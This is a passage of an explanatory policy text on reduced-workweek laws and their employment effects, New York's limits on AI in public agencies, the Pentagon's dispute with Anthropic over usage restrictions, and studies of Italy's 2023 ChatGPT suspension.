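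The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. This belief is closest to the truth in a short slump, when firms have few orders and little time to change how they work. Gianella (2006), in *Les trente-cinq heures*, accepts that work-sharing can reduce unemployment in such periods, but uses a labor-market model to estimate that the French laws reduced employment over the medium term.

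Some forecasts of mass unemployment from AI also assume that the amount of work is fixed. If it can change, automating tasks does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs, and shortening working hours does not necessarily increase it.

### The laws of 1998 and 2000

The 1998 law announced the 35-hour week and offered payroll tax relief to firms that switched early. To qualify, a firm generally had to cut hours by 10 percent and either increase its staff by 6 percent or save a similar number of jobs it would otherwise have eliminated. The second law, in 2000, made 35 hours the standard week for firms with more than 20 employees, and for smaller firms from 2002. It also continued the tax relief, which was largest for low-paid workers.

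Employees could still work more than 35 hours a week, but employers normally had to pay 25 percent extra for the additional hours. Many managers and professionals continued to work long days and received extra days off instead. In 2003 a new government allowed more overtime and made the tax relief available to firms that had not adopted the shorter week.

### From 400,000 new jobs to none

Early evaluations credited the reform with 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, mostly by comparing firms that switched early with firms that had not. The early firms did hire more, but they had chosen to switch and had received tax relief that often required them to hire. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter week.

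*The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared employees of large and small firms before and after the 35-hour law applied to large firms. Total employment did not change, but more people changed jobs because firms let go of workers who had become more expensive.

Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France to test whether the 35-hour week created jobs. Alsace and the neighboring department of Moselle belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918 and still have two public holidays that the rest of France lacks, Good Friday and December 26. For a time, employers there could count those days toward the required cut in hours, so they had to shorten the week only to 35 hours and 21 minutes. If shorter hours created jobs, Alsace-Moselle should have gained fewer than the rest of France. Chemin and Wasmer reported in 2009 that hours had fallen less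 there but employment had done no worse, which cast doubt on work-sharing.

The result depended partly on a coding error. Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, reran the analysis and found that the software had treated every worker whose firm size was unknown as an employee of a large firm. In four of the years, firm size was unknown for everyone in the survey. After he corrected the error and allowed for the region's position on the German border, hours had fallen as much in Alsace-Moselle as elsewhere. Without a difference in hours, the comparison cannot show how shorter hours affected jobs. Chemin and Wasmer replied and published an erratum in 2017.

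Even with correct code, the method was unlikely to detect an effect. The holidays accounted for 21 minutes of the four-hour cut, or about 9 percent. If the full cut had created 350,000 jobs, around 1.5 percent of French employment, employment in Alsace-Moselle would have fallen behind by about 0.13 percent. The survey covered about 50,000 working or job-seeking people a year, and roughly a twentieth of the population lives in the region, so the gap would have amounted to about three respondents.

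The newest and most informative evaluation, *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026), uses difference-in-differences to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. It follows both groups until 2001, just before the smaller firms had to comply. The law cut the average week at the larger firms by about two hours relative to the smaller ones. This was only half the legal reduction because some larger firms had not switched by then and some smaller ones had switched early. Total hours worked fell by 6 percent and value added (sales minus purchased inputs) by 1 percent, while the number of jobs did not change.

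Carry and colleagues estimate that without the tax relief, the shorter week would have reduced employment by 4 percent. They compared firms with different mixes of full-time and low-paid workers. Firms with many full-time workers were more exposed to the hours cut, while firms with many low-paid workers stood to gain more from the relief. The relief offset the job losses, and each job it saved cost the government 63 percent of a year's gross wage. This calculation assumes that effects grow in proportion to a firm's exposure. In a cruder comparison, employment also fell by 4 percent in firms with many full-time workers and little tax relief.

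Defenders of the reform reject this account of the subsidies. Attac, a French campaign group, had earlier argued that no reasonable economist could attribute the jobs created to the tax relief. But the new estimates show no net gain in jobs to attribute to either the shorter week or the relief.

Although the total was unchanged, the effects also differed by skill level. *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (2026), by the same team, reports that firms hired enough additional higher-skill workers to replace the lost hours, while lower-skill workers lost both jobs and earnings even though the tax relief favored them.

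### Portugal, Germany and South Korea

Other countries shortened the week without tax relief on the French scale, which makes the effect of the hours cut easier to see.

| Reform | Change in weekly hours | Who was compared | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1982 | 40 to 39 | Workers on the old and new hours | Losses of 2–4% |
| West Germany, from 1985 | 40 to between 35 and 39, by industry | Industries | No gain, probably a loss |
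| Portugal, 1996 | 44 to 40 | Affected and unaffected firms | −2% |
| France, 2000, with tax relief | 39 to 35 | Larger and smaller firms | No change |
| South Korea, 2018 | Maximum cut from 68 to 52 | Workplaces just above and below 300 employees | No significant change |

The estimate for 1982 comes from *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002), which followed people already in work and so could not count new hires. Minimum-wage workers suffered most, because employers could not cut their monthly pay to match the shorter hours.

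The clearest test comes from Portugal, where a law cut the standard week to 42 hours in 1997 and to 40 in 1998. Employers could not reduce monthly pay and received no compensation. In *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024) found that hourly wages at affected firms rose by 6 percent and sales fell by 4 percent. Sales per hour rose by 4.4 percent, so higher productivity made up for much of the extra cost but not all of it.

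Portuguese firms cut jobs by hiring less rather than by dismissing people. As a share of the workforce, new hires fell by 2.4 percentage points. Departures also fell, by 0.9 points, probably because fewer people quit once they had shorter hours at the same pay. So a policy meant to spread work to people without jobs mostly helped people who already had them, and China's dismissal rules may do the same.

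An older study of the same reform, by Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours, found the opposite. It compared combinations of region and industry, and employment grew faster where the law affected more workers. This method could capture jobs that moved to unaffected firms, which a comparison of firms counts as losses, but it is worse at separating the law's effects from those of other local events. Asai and colleagues describe the study as the only one to link a cut in standard hours with higher employment, apart from French research complicated by the subsidies.

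In West Germany, unions negotiated cuts in working hours industry by industry, beginning with metalworking. Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that actual hours fell almost as much as standard hours and that hourly wages rose enough to protect monthly pay. People who kept their jobs gained free time, but overall employment was probably lower as a result.

South Korea's 2018 law limiting total working hours, including overtime, applied first to workplaces with at least 300 employees. *Time to Innovate* (Hwang and Kim, 2025) compared people at workplaces just above and just below that size. Those at the larger workplaces worked two to three hours a week less, mainly because they gave up regular weekend work. Neither employment nor output changed significantly, and Hwang and Kim infer that some of the hours previously worked had produced very little.

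### How much a shorter week costs

When weekly pay stays the same, the rise in hourly labor cost is the old hours divided by the new hours, minus one. For France's cut from 39 hours to 35, that is 39/35 − 1, or 11.4 percent. Output per hour must rise by 11.4 percent to keep the labor cost of each product unchanged. The government can instead offset the increase by paying part of the wage. That part is less than 11.4 percent because it is a percentage of the new, higher hourly wage.

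| Weekly hours | Rise in hourly cost, and the productivity gain that cancels it | Share of pay a subsidy must cover to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 40 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 40 to 36 | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 39 to 35 | 11.4% | 10.3% |
| 40 to 32 | 25.0% | 20.0% |

French firms could not avoid the increase in hourly labor costs by using overtime. A firm that kept an employee at 39 hours a week and paid the 25 percent premium on the last four hours would have raised its average hourly cost by 14.3 percent.

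These figures show the full cost before anyone adjusts, but French employers held back raises between the reform's announcement and its start. According to Carry and colleagues, hourly wages at firms that switched because of the law rose by only about 5 percent relative to firms that did not, and the tax relief reduced the rise in labor cost to about 2 percent. Hayden (2006), in *France's 35-Hour Week*, calls the reform a "qualified success" partly because businesses avoided large cost increases. He also reports that most employees on 35 hours said their quality of life had improved, although some, mostly lower-paid, had to accept less regular schedules and more intense work.

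The productivity gain that makes a shorter week affordable also removes the need to hire. Suppose the insurer's 100 handlers each earn $1,000 for a 40-hour week and settle one claim an hour. Together they settle 4,000 claims a week, at a wage cost of $25 each. The next table shows the effect of cutting their week to 32 hours at the same pay.

| Claims settled per hour | Handlers needed for 4,000 claims | Wage cost per claim |
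|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 125 | $31.25 |
| Up 10% | 114 | $28.41 |
| Up 25% | 100 | $25.00 |

The insurer cannot have both the new jobs and the unchanged costs that supporters of a shorter week often promise. It creates 25 jobs only if productivity does not improve, and its costs then rise by a quarter. If productivity rises by a quarter, its costs stay the same but it hires nobody.

A subsidy can deliver both, but it is expensive. With productivity unchanged, the government would have to pay $200 a week for each of 125 handlers, or $25,000 a week in total. That equals the full $1,000 weekly wage for each of the 25 new jobs. The government would recover some of the money through taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

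Higher labor costs also make more software worth buying. If AI could settle a claim for $28, the insurer would have no reason to use it while a handler cost $25 per claim. If the handler's cost rose to $31.25, AI would save $3.25 per claim. The insurer could then automate the 100 existing jobs, even though the law was meant to create 25 more.

### Evidence that firms bought machines or software

Few researchers have directly tested whether shorter hours lead to automation. In Portugal, firms in industries that relied heavily on machinery and other capital cut more jobs and had larger gains in sales per hour, as would be expected if they were replacing workers with machines. Asai and colleagues also split industries into two halves by how many of their hours the law affected. Capital use grew about 1.4 percent more in the more affected half, but the margin of error was nearly twice that size.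 The increase was larger for computers and communications equipment than for other capital.

Hwang and Kim studied South Korea's working-time law and found no significant change in spending on buildings and machinery. Software spending rose significantly in only one of four tests, so chance may explain the rise. The law is also a weak test of the cost argument, because people who gave up weekend shifts could also lose the pay for them, so an hour of work did not necessarily become more expensive.

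Two pieces in the Korean press suggest that some firms did automate. An editorial, *A 52-Hour Workweek Without Evenings or Income*, asserts that large companies made up for the lost hours with automation but gives no figures. The Asia Business Daily reported a survey of venture firms in which 17.1 percent named higher costs, for management as well as equipment, as their main difficulty with the 52-hour limit.

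The largest estimate comes from Ma and La (2024), who used data on 25 rich countries from 2011 to 2017. A 1 percent fall in the hours of workers in simple manual jobs was associated with about 1.1 percent more automation. But automation can also reduce these workers' hours, and it is hard to tell from a comparison of countries which change caused the other.

Carry and colleagues found that productivity in France still rose by about 2 percent after they accounted for capital, the mix of skills and the tendency of long hours to be less productive. Extra machines therefore can't explain that part of the gain, but better scheduling or harder work may.

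The evidence is too thin to show that a shorter week speeds up automation by any particular amount. Most of it predates rented AI models, which let firms respond to higher wages faster than they could in Portugal in 1997. South Korean firms appear to have cut robot purchases when tax relief shrank by two percentage points, so an 11 or 25 percent change in labor costs could affect automation considerably.

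### Four-day-week trials

Recent trials of a four-day week have reported much better results than the laws produced. In the largest British trial, in 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, revenue held up, and 56 of the companies kept the shorter week afterward.

All of those companies volunteered. Firms that expect a shorter week to disrupt their business do not sign up, so the trials mostly include firms that can cancel meetings and cut unproductive time. A column on European working-time reforms published by CEPR, a network of economists, warns that such experiments may not isolate the effect of shorter hours.

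In Portugal, firms that had agreed to shorter hours fared better than firms that were required to adopt them. Before the 1996 law, some employers' associations and unions had already negotiated shorter hours for their industries. Firms under those agreements lost neither jobs nor sales, and their output per hour rose as much as their hourly wages. Firms that shortened hours because of the law lost 2 percent of their jobs and 4 percent of their sales. The first group had agreed to shorter hours because it could afford them, so a government that assumed every firm would get the same results would have expected no losses.

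### Sharing AI's gains or slowing its spread

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a shorter week as a way for workers to benefit from the gains of AI and automation. His Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in March 2024, would have lowered the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 in stages and barred employers from cutting pay to match. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

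Most other current plans have older aims. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, campaigned on cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 36 without a pay cut, and eventually to 32. *South Korea's 4.5-day workweek plan stirs business backlash* (Ahn, 2025) reports that Lee wants to bring the country's long working hours below the average for rich countries by 2030. In 2026, Mexico adopted a cut from 48 hours to 40. Brazil is debating a cut, and Spain's parliament blocked one in 2025. Common Weal, a Scottish think tank, argues that people misjudge even the French reform when they measure it by jobs and output, because its purpose was to give people more time.

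A shorter week makes sense as a way to share the gains from AI once those gains exist. If AI let the insurer's handlers settle 25 percent more claims an hour, the company could keep all 100 of them on 32 hours at full pay, and each claim would still cost $25. Without a law, it would probably keep 80 people on 40 hours and save $20,000 a week. The law would turn that saving into free time for the staff, at the expense of shareholders or of customers who would have paid lower premiums.

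So far, AI saves much less than the 20 percent of working time needed to cut a 40-hour week to 32 hours. According to Meng and Chen's survey figures, it saves 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all working hours, which would shorten a 40-hour week by 34 to 53 minutes. Some occupations may reach 20 percent long before others, so a single national limit would suit them badly. Agreements by industry, as in Germany, could follow the gains more closely, but they would not help workers without a union.

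A shorter week at full pay gives employers more reason to adopt AI, because it raises the price of human work. Casar's token tax would make AI 3 percent more expensive, while Sanders's bill would have made an hour of human work up to 25 percent more expensive. Congress would have had to add a 25 percent tax on AI to keep the relative price of the two the same. Reducing weekly pay in line with hours would avoid most of this problem, although per-person costs such as training and US health insurance would still be spread over fewer hours. But a claims handler whose week was cut from 40 hours to 32 would then lose a fifth of her income.

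## New York's rules on AI in state agencies and public procurement

Most of the policies so far act on private firms. Governments also employ people and buy software, so they can slow AI in their own offices without regulating anyone else. They can limit which tasks their agencies give to machines. They can also refuse to buy software that does not meet their conditions, which may lead suppliers to change what they sell to other customers.

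On December 21, 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which set conditions on state agencies' AI purchases and limited the use of AI to replace public employees. Lawmakers deleted the purchasing conditions before they took effect, but kept the limits on replacing employees and later extended them to nearly every public employer in the state.

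### The act as Hochul signed it

The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023) applied to software that uses algorithms or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". It covered programs that only recommend whether to grant a benefit, but exempted spreadsheets, spellcheckers and tools for internal chores such as ordering supplies.

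Agencies needed "meaningful human review" to use such software to deliver benefits or for anything else that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. The reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it and be able to overrule it. The same requirement applied to buying a system for these purposes. Agencies also had to assess each system for accuracy, bias and security at least every two years, publish the results, and stop using any system that proved discriminatory.

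Because human review alone may preserve few jobs, the act also protected employees' jobs and duties directly. Agencies could not use automated systems in ways that cost employees their positions, hours or pay, and they could not transfer employees' existing duties to a system even if no one lost any of these. They also could not give a system future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, so a benefits office expecting 20 percent more applications could not have left the extra ones to software.

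### Fourteen months of amendments

New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill to amend it. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, describes two rounds of this process.

| Rule | Dec. 2024 | Feb. 2025 | Dec. 2025 | Feb. 2026 (current law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Required | Removed | Partly restored | Removed |
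| Impact assessments | Required | Removed | Restored | Removed |
| Public inventory of AI systems | None | Added | Second inventory added | Second inventory removed |
| Ban on displacing employees or transferring existing duties | State agencies | State agencies | Schools and public universities added | Counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges added |
| Ban on transferring future duties | Yes | Removed | No | No |

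The rules on human review and impact assessments never applied to any agency. The job protections have applied to state agencies since July 2025 and expire on July 1, 2028, according to the New York State Senate text of the first amendment to the law. New York's technology office has a policy requiring human oversight of AI, but in April 2025 the state comptroller found that nobody was checking whether agencies followed it.

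The act's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, justified its first amendment partly by calling some original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. She has since blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules. There is little public record of the negotiations, so it is hard to tell who wanted which change.

Public-sector unions supported the job protections and helped draft the 2025 extension. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) argued that governments often use AI without oversight and without the knowledge of the people it affects, and that schools were considering it for counseling and tutoring. This is a strong argument for the human-review rules, which New York repealed. It supports the job protections only if having an employee do the task leads to better decisions.

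Critics object that taxpayers fund the protected work and get slower services. The Manhattan Institute cites a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. That is just under 6 percent of a 7.5-hour day, equivalent to almost six extra caseworkers in an office of 100. But the assistant helped civil servants with work they kept, while New York's law restricts AI that takes over the work. The law still allows many tools like this assistant, though it may block uses of AI that would save more.

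### What agencies have disclosed

The technology office published its first inventory on December 30, 2025. Only 13 of about 100 agencies had reported any AI use, listing 19 programs in total, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The programs ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people.

Zou found well-publicized systems missing from the list. The motor vehicle department had left out the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show it uses Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats. The list also omitted the chatbots that seven county social services departments use to handle calls about benefits. The head of the technology office told legislators that the list was probably incomplete.

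The law may discourage agencies from disclosing their AI systems because it uses the same definition for the inventory and the job protections. Justia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inventory* (2025) reproduces that definition. An agency that lists a program therefore concedes that it is not allowed to use the program to take over employees' duties. It avoids both obligations if it decides that the program falls outside the definition. Confusion about vague guidance is a simpler explanation for most of the gaps in the inventory, but the incentive to omit systems will grow if unions start to use the inventory as evidence.

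No one has measured whether the act slowed AI in New York's government. The Manhattan Institute searched court and labor-board decisions and found no dispute under the act, though such cases often become public only a year or more after filing. The closest example is from Nassau County, where a union complained in September 2025 that the district attorney's office had cut members' overtime by automating the entry of case records. The act did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on its contract and bargaining law.

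Researchers could use the staggered start dates for a difference-in-differences study comparing state agencies, where the law's protections began in July 2025, with counties and cities, where they began in February 2026. But seven months is a short time to see an effect on staffing, and the inventory is too incomplete to measure AI use.

### One in seven jobs in the state

State and local governments in New York employ roughly 1.4 million people, according to federal payroll statistics. That is about one in seven jobs in the state, but less than 1 percent of jobs in the country. The original act covered only the state's own workforce of around 250,000. Outside New York City, municipalities and school districts employed 452,298 people full-time in 2022, more than 60 percent of them in school districts. Many of the people the law now protects are therefore teachers, whose jobs AI was unlikely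 to take soon.

Even if every state adopted the same rule, it would cover only about 20 million people, or one in eight US jobs. The Manhattan Institute lists bills that would extend similar ideas to New York's private employers, including a surcharge of 2 percent of business income on corporations that replace more than a set number of workers with AI.

New York's public employers' share of AI spending is harder to estimate because the act does not require agencies to disclose costs. If they spent as much on AI per worker as other employers, they would account for just under 1 percent of US employers' AI spending. The real share is probably smaller because technology and finance companies spend heavily on AI.

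A customer of that size cannot expect developers to redesign their models, and the surviving job protections do not require them to. A supplier can sell the same product whether or not an agency lets it replace workers. The deleted purchasing condition could have had more effect outside the state, because a supplier that built good review tools for New York, such as a record of why the software recommended denying a claim, could have sold them elsewhere at little extra cost.

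Suppliers can also make a separate version of a product for an important customer. Anthropic built Claude Gov for US national security agencies, with fewer safeguards than its commercial model. Anthropic's other customers kept the commercial model, so the government's requirements did not set a standard for the market.

### Contractors, vacant posts and narrow definitions

New York's job protections cover public employees but not contractors' staff. A company that already answers calls for a state agency can therefore replace its own workers with a chatbot. An agency would run a greater legal risk if it moved its employees' work to such a company, because a union could argue that AI had indirectly displaced those employees. The original act's review rules covered any entity acting on an agency's behalf, but the first amendment to the act deleted that wording.

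Retirements create a less certain loophole. The law bars agencies from transferring to AI duties "currently performed by employees". When a caseworker retires and colleagues take over her files, employees still perform those duties. But if the post stays empty and the work stops, an agency could later argue that nobody currently performs it and give it to AI. The deleted clause on future duties would have made that argument much harder. The Manhattan Institute thinks the existing wording already prevents agencies from automating as people leave, but no court has interpreted it.

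The definition of AI leaves more automation unrestricted. It covers only systems that may "directly impact the public", so it probably excludes software that takes over internal bookkeeping. It also excludes simple rule-based automation, which the original act covered. An agency could lawfully replace clerks with a program that follows fixed instructions, such as one that sends a reminder when a form lacks a signature, but might break the law if it used a language model for the same job.

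Agencies may still avoid AI that the law permits, which would slow adoption more than the law requires. A manager who wrongly decides that a letter-drafting tool is exempt could face a union complaint, but if the manager avoids the tool, the slower letters mostly affect the public.

The job protections contain no waiver for agencies that are short of staff or facing a surge in applications. According to the Manhattan Institute, unions cannot bargain them away because they are a legal minimum. Legislators can still change the law, which will lapse in 2028 if they do nothing. Repeal has so far been the main way to avoid New York's rules, and it has removed human review twice.

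### Federal purchasing in the other direction

A large buyer can also speed up adoption, as the US government has been trying to do. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI. It kept some safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, for uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use by giving written reasons. In companion guidance on purchasing, the office told agencies to buy AI competitively and favor American products.

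The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, also made AI cheap to try. In August 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply AI to all three branches for $1. The Manhattan Institute reports that federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting.

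The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further and set out to use its buying power to remove suppliers' own restrictions on how their AI is used. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services let the department put the AI to "any lawful use". Such restrictions, set in suppliers' terms of service, can slow the deployment of AI.

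### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic considered its model too unreliable for autonomous killing and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its model or block forbidden uses by technical means.

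Hegseth replied that the department would never give a supplier a veto, and that many other suppliers had not raised these concerns. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, which lets the department exclude suppliers it suspects of exposing it to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

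The ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic put far more pressure on the company than the loss of its own contract. That contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A buyer that can control whom its other suppliers deal with has influence well beyond what it spends.

The department had issued the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts. On August 27 the California court ruled for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and exceeded its powers under one of the statutes. The court noted that the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use.

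Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what their tools will do, but they could have avoided that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help them do so.

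A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25, two to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic out of purchases covered by that statute.

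A complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its restrictions. The California court accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so the department can keep demanding "any lawful use" and buy from companies that agree. One supplier's refusal changes which model the military uses, but it would slow military use of AI only if the other capable suppliers also refused or had noticeably worse models.

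## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023

In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. Unlike a restriction on AI in government offices, this affected everyone in Italy. The Garante acted to protect privacy, not jobs, but because neighboring countries kept ChatGPT, economists could use difference-in-differences to estimate how the sudden loss of a widely used AI service affected people's work.

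### The order and the return

On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante opened an investigation and issued an emergency order on March 30.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the Garante found several breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT also made inaccurate statements about people, and nothing prevented children under 13 from using it.

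The order told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in practice meant closing the service there. The blog post *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023) reports that ChatGPT kept working until OpenAI switched it off on the evening of March 31. According to ISACA, an association of IT professionals, OpenAI blocked visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and its rough location. Lokmat Times reported that the company also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

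The block covered only ChatGPT. A user on OpenAI's forum pointed out in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* that Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot was built on an OpenAI model, still worked. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, also still worked.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI met the first seven by April 30. Service returned on April 28.

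By then OpenAI had published a notice about its use of personal data in training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and let users keep their conversations out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to do this, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

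The last two conditions caused more trouble because they were due after the service had returned, when the Garante had less leverage. OpenAI ran newspaper notices in May to tell Italians how their data was used, and the Garante objected that it had not agreed to them beforehand and that they would reach too few people. OpenAI did not choose a company to verify users' ages until late September.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land (2026). The changes OpenAI made to resume service in Italy are therefore the main lasting result of the case.

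### What happened to developers' output

Researchers looked for the suspension's effects in data from GitHub, a website where software developers store and share code, because it keeps a public, time-stamped record of their work.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while ChatGPT was still unavailable. They followed more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, half the usual 2.4 percent, in the first two working days of the suspension. There was no significant difference over the next three.

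The 50 percent figure is weak evidence of lost work. A release is a finished version for others to download, so a developer who postponed one by two days would count as having produced nothing. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no significant fall, nor was there one among developers without a listed organization. The margin of error is also very wide, from about 9 to 91 percent.

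Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the first four working days. They found no significant change in the share of developers who produced anything on a given day. Italian developers closed about a third fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements), but this result is only marginally significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

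The 2024 paper also splits developers by experience. Among those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something rose by about 8 percent, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. More experienced developers' output did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners wrong answers that they could not recognize, and they cite a test in which it got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. They also consider that it may have distracted people. On one measure of working time in their appendix, the less experienced Italians were active on GitHub about 16 percent longer, so they may have produced more because they worked more.

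Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They measured output by counting new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code to a project. Italian output fell by 8.7 percent in the first week of the block and by 6.4 percent over all four weeks, then returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts and did not fall significantly among the others.

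| Days of the block studied | Compared with | What counted as output | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–4 | Austria, France | Chance of a software release, among developers with a listed organization | −50% |
| April 3–6 | Austria, France, Spain | Chance of producing anything that day | +3%, not significant |
| First week | France, Portugal | Number of projects, code changes and proposals | −8.7% |
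| All four weeks | France, Portugal | Number of projects, code changes and proposals | −6.4% |

### Why the estimates differ

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's window of a few days was too short to capture the effects of losing ChatGPT. But Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate is larger for the first week than for the full month, so the short window cannot explain the whole disagreement.

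The choice of measure matters more. If a developer who usually saves eight changes a day now saves three, the 2025 study counts most of a day's output as lost, but the 2024 study counts no loss because it measures only whether the developer produced anything. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead, so the measure is probably not the full explanation either.

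The papers also use different baselines. The 2024 paper compares the block with four days in the previous week, and the 2025 paper compares it with the previous eight weeks. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures show Italian output slipping a little relative to the other countries during those eight weeks. None of the weekly differences is significant, but the fall shrinks from 6.4 percent to about 4 percent if the baseline is only the last four weeks before the block. The block probably caused some of the fall, because a steady decline would not have reversed when ChatGPT returned.

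The two teams also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the suspension. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to 2024 and Bard's to July 2023. Bonabi and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that developers had no other general chatbot, but this overlooks Bing.

Developers could also use GitHub Copilot, a program that completes code as they type. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers switched to it by comparing projects according to whether Copilot fully supported their programming languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the fully supported projects and 8.5 percent in the others. Switching to Copilot could explain this difference, but it is small enough that it could also be due to chance. All these estimates measure the effect of losing one product on people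 who had partial substitutes, and losing every AI tool at once could have had a larger effect.

### How evasion shrinks the measured effect

The studies compare everyone in Italy with everyone in the other countries, including Italians who never used ChatGPT and those who got around the block. If evaders worked as before, the measured fall is roughly:

measured fall = share who used ChatGPT × share of users who stayed cut off × fall for each person cut off

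If 40 percent of developers used ChatGPT and losing it cut their output by 20 percent, a perfectly enforced block would reduce average output by 0.4 × 20 = 8 percent. The reduction would be 4 percent if half the users evaded the block and zero if all of them did. Likewise, if half of Italy's users evaded the block, the 6.4 percent effect that Bonabi and colleagues measured would have been 12.8 percent under perfect enforcement.

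Researchers need to correct for this bias toward zero to estimate how valuable ChatGPT was to developers. But a government estimating the effect of a block should include people who evaded it, since some people will evade any real block.

Evasion can also bias the estimate the other way, because developers lose output while they set up a workaround, even if they regain access to ChatGPT the same day. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief fall in their 2023 results mainly to time spent on workarounds.

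### Searches for a way around

The easiest workaround was a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. OpenAI checked only where a connection appeared to come from, so someone in Italy using a server in Switzerland appeared to be in Switzerland. Guides explaining how to do this appeared online almost at once.

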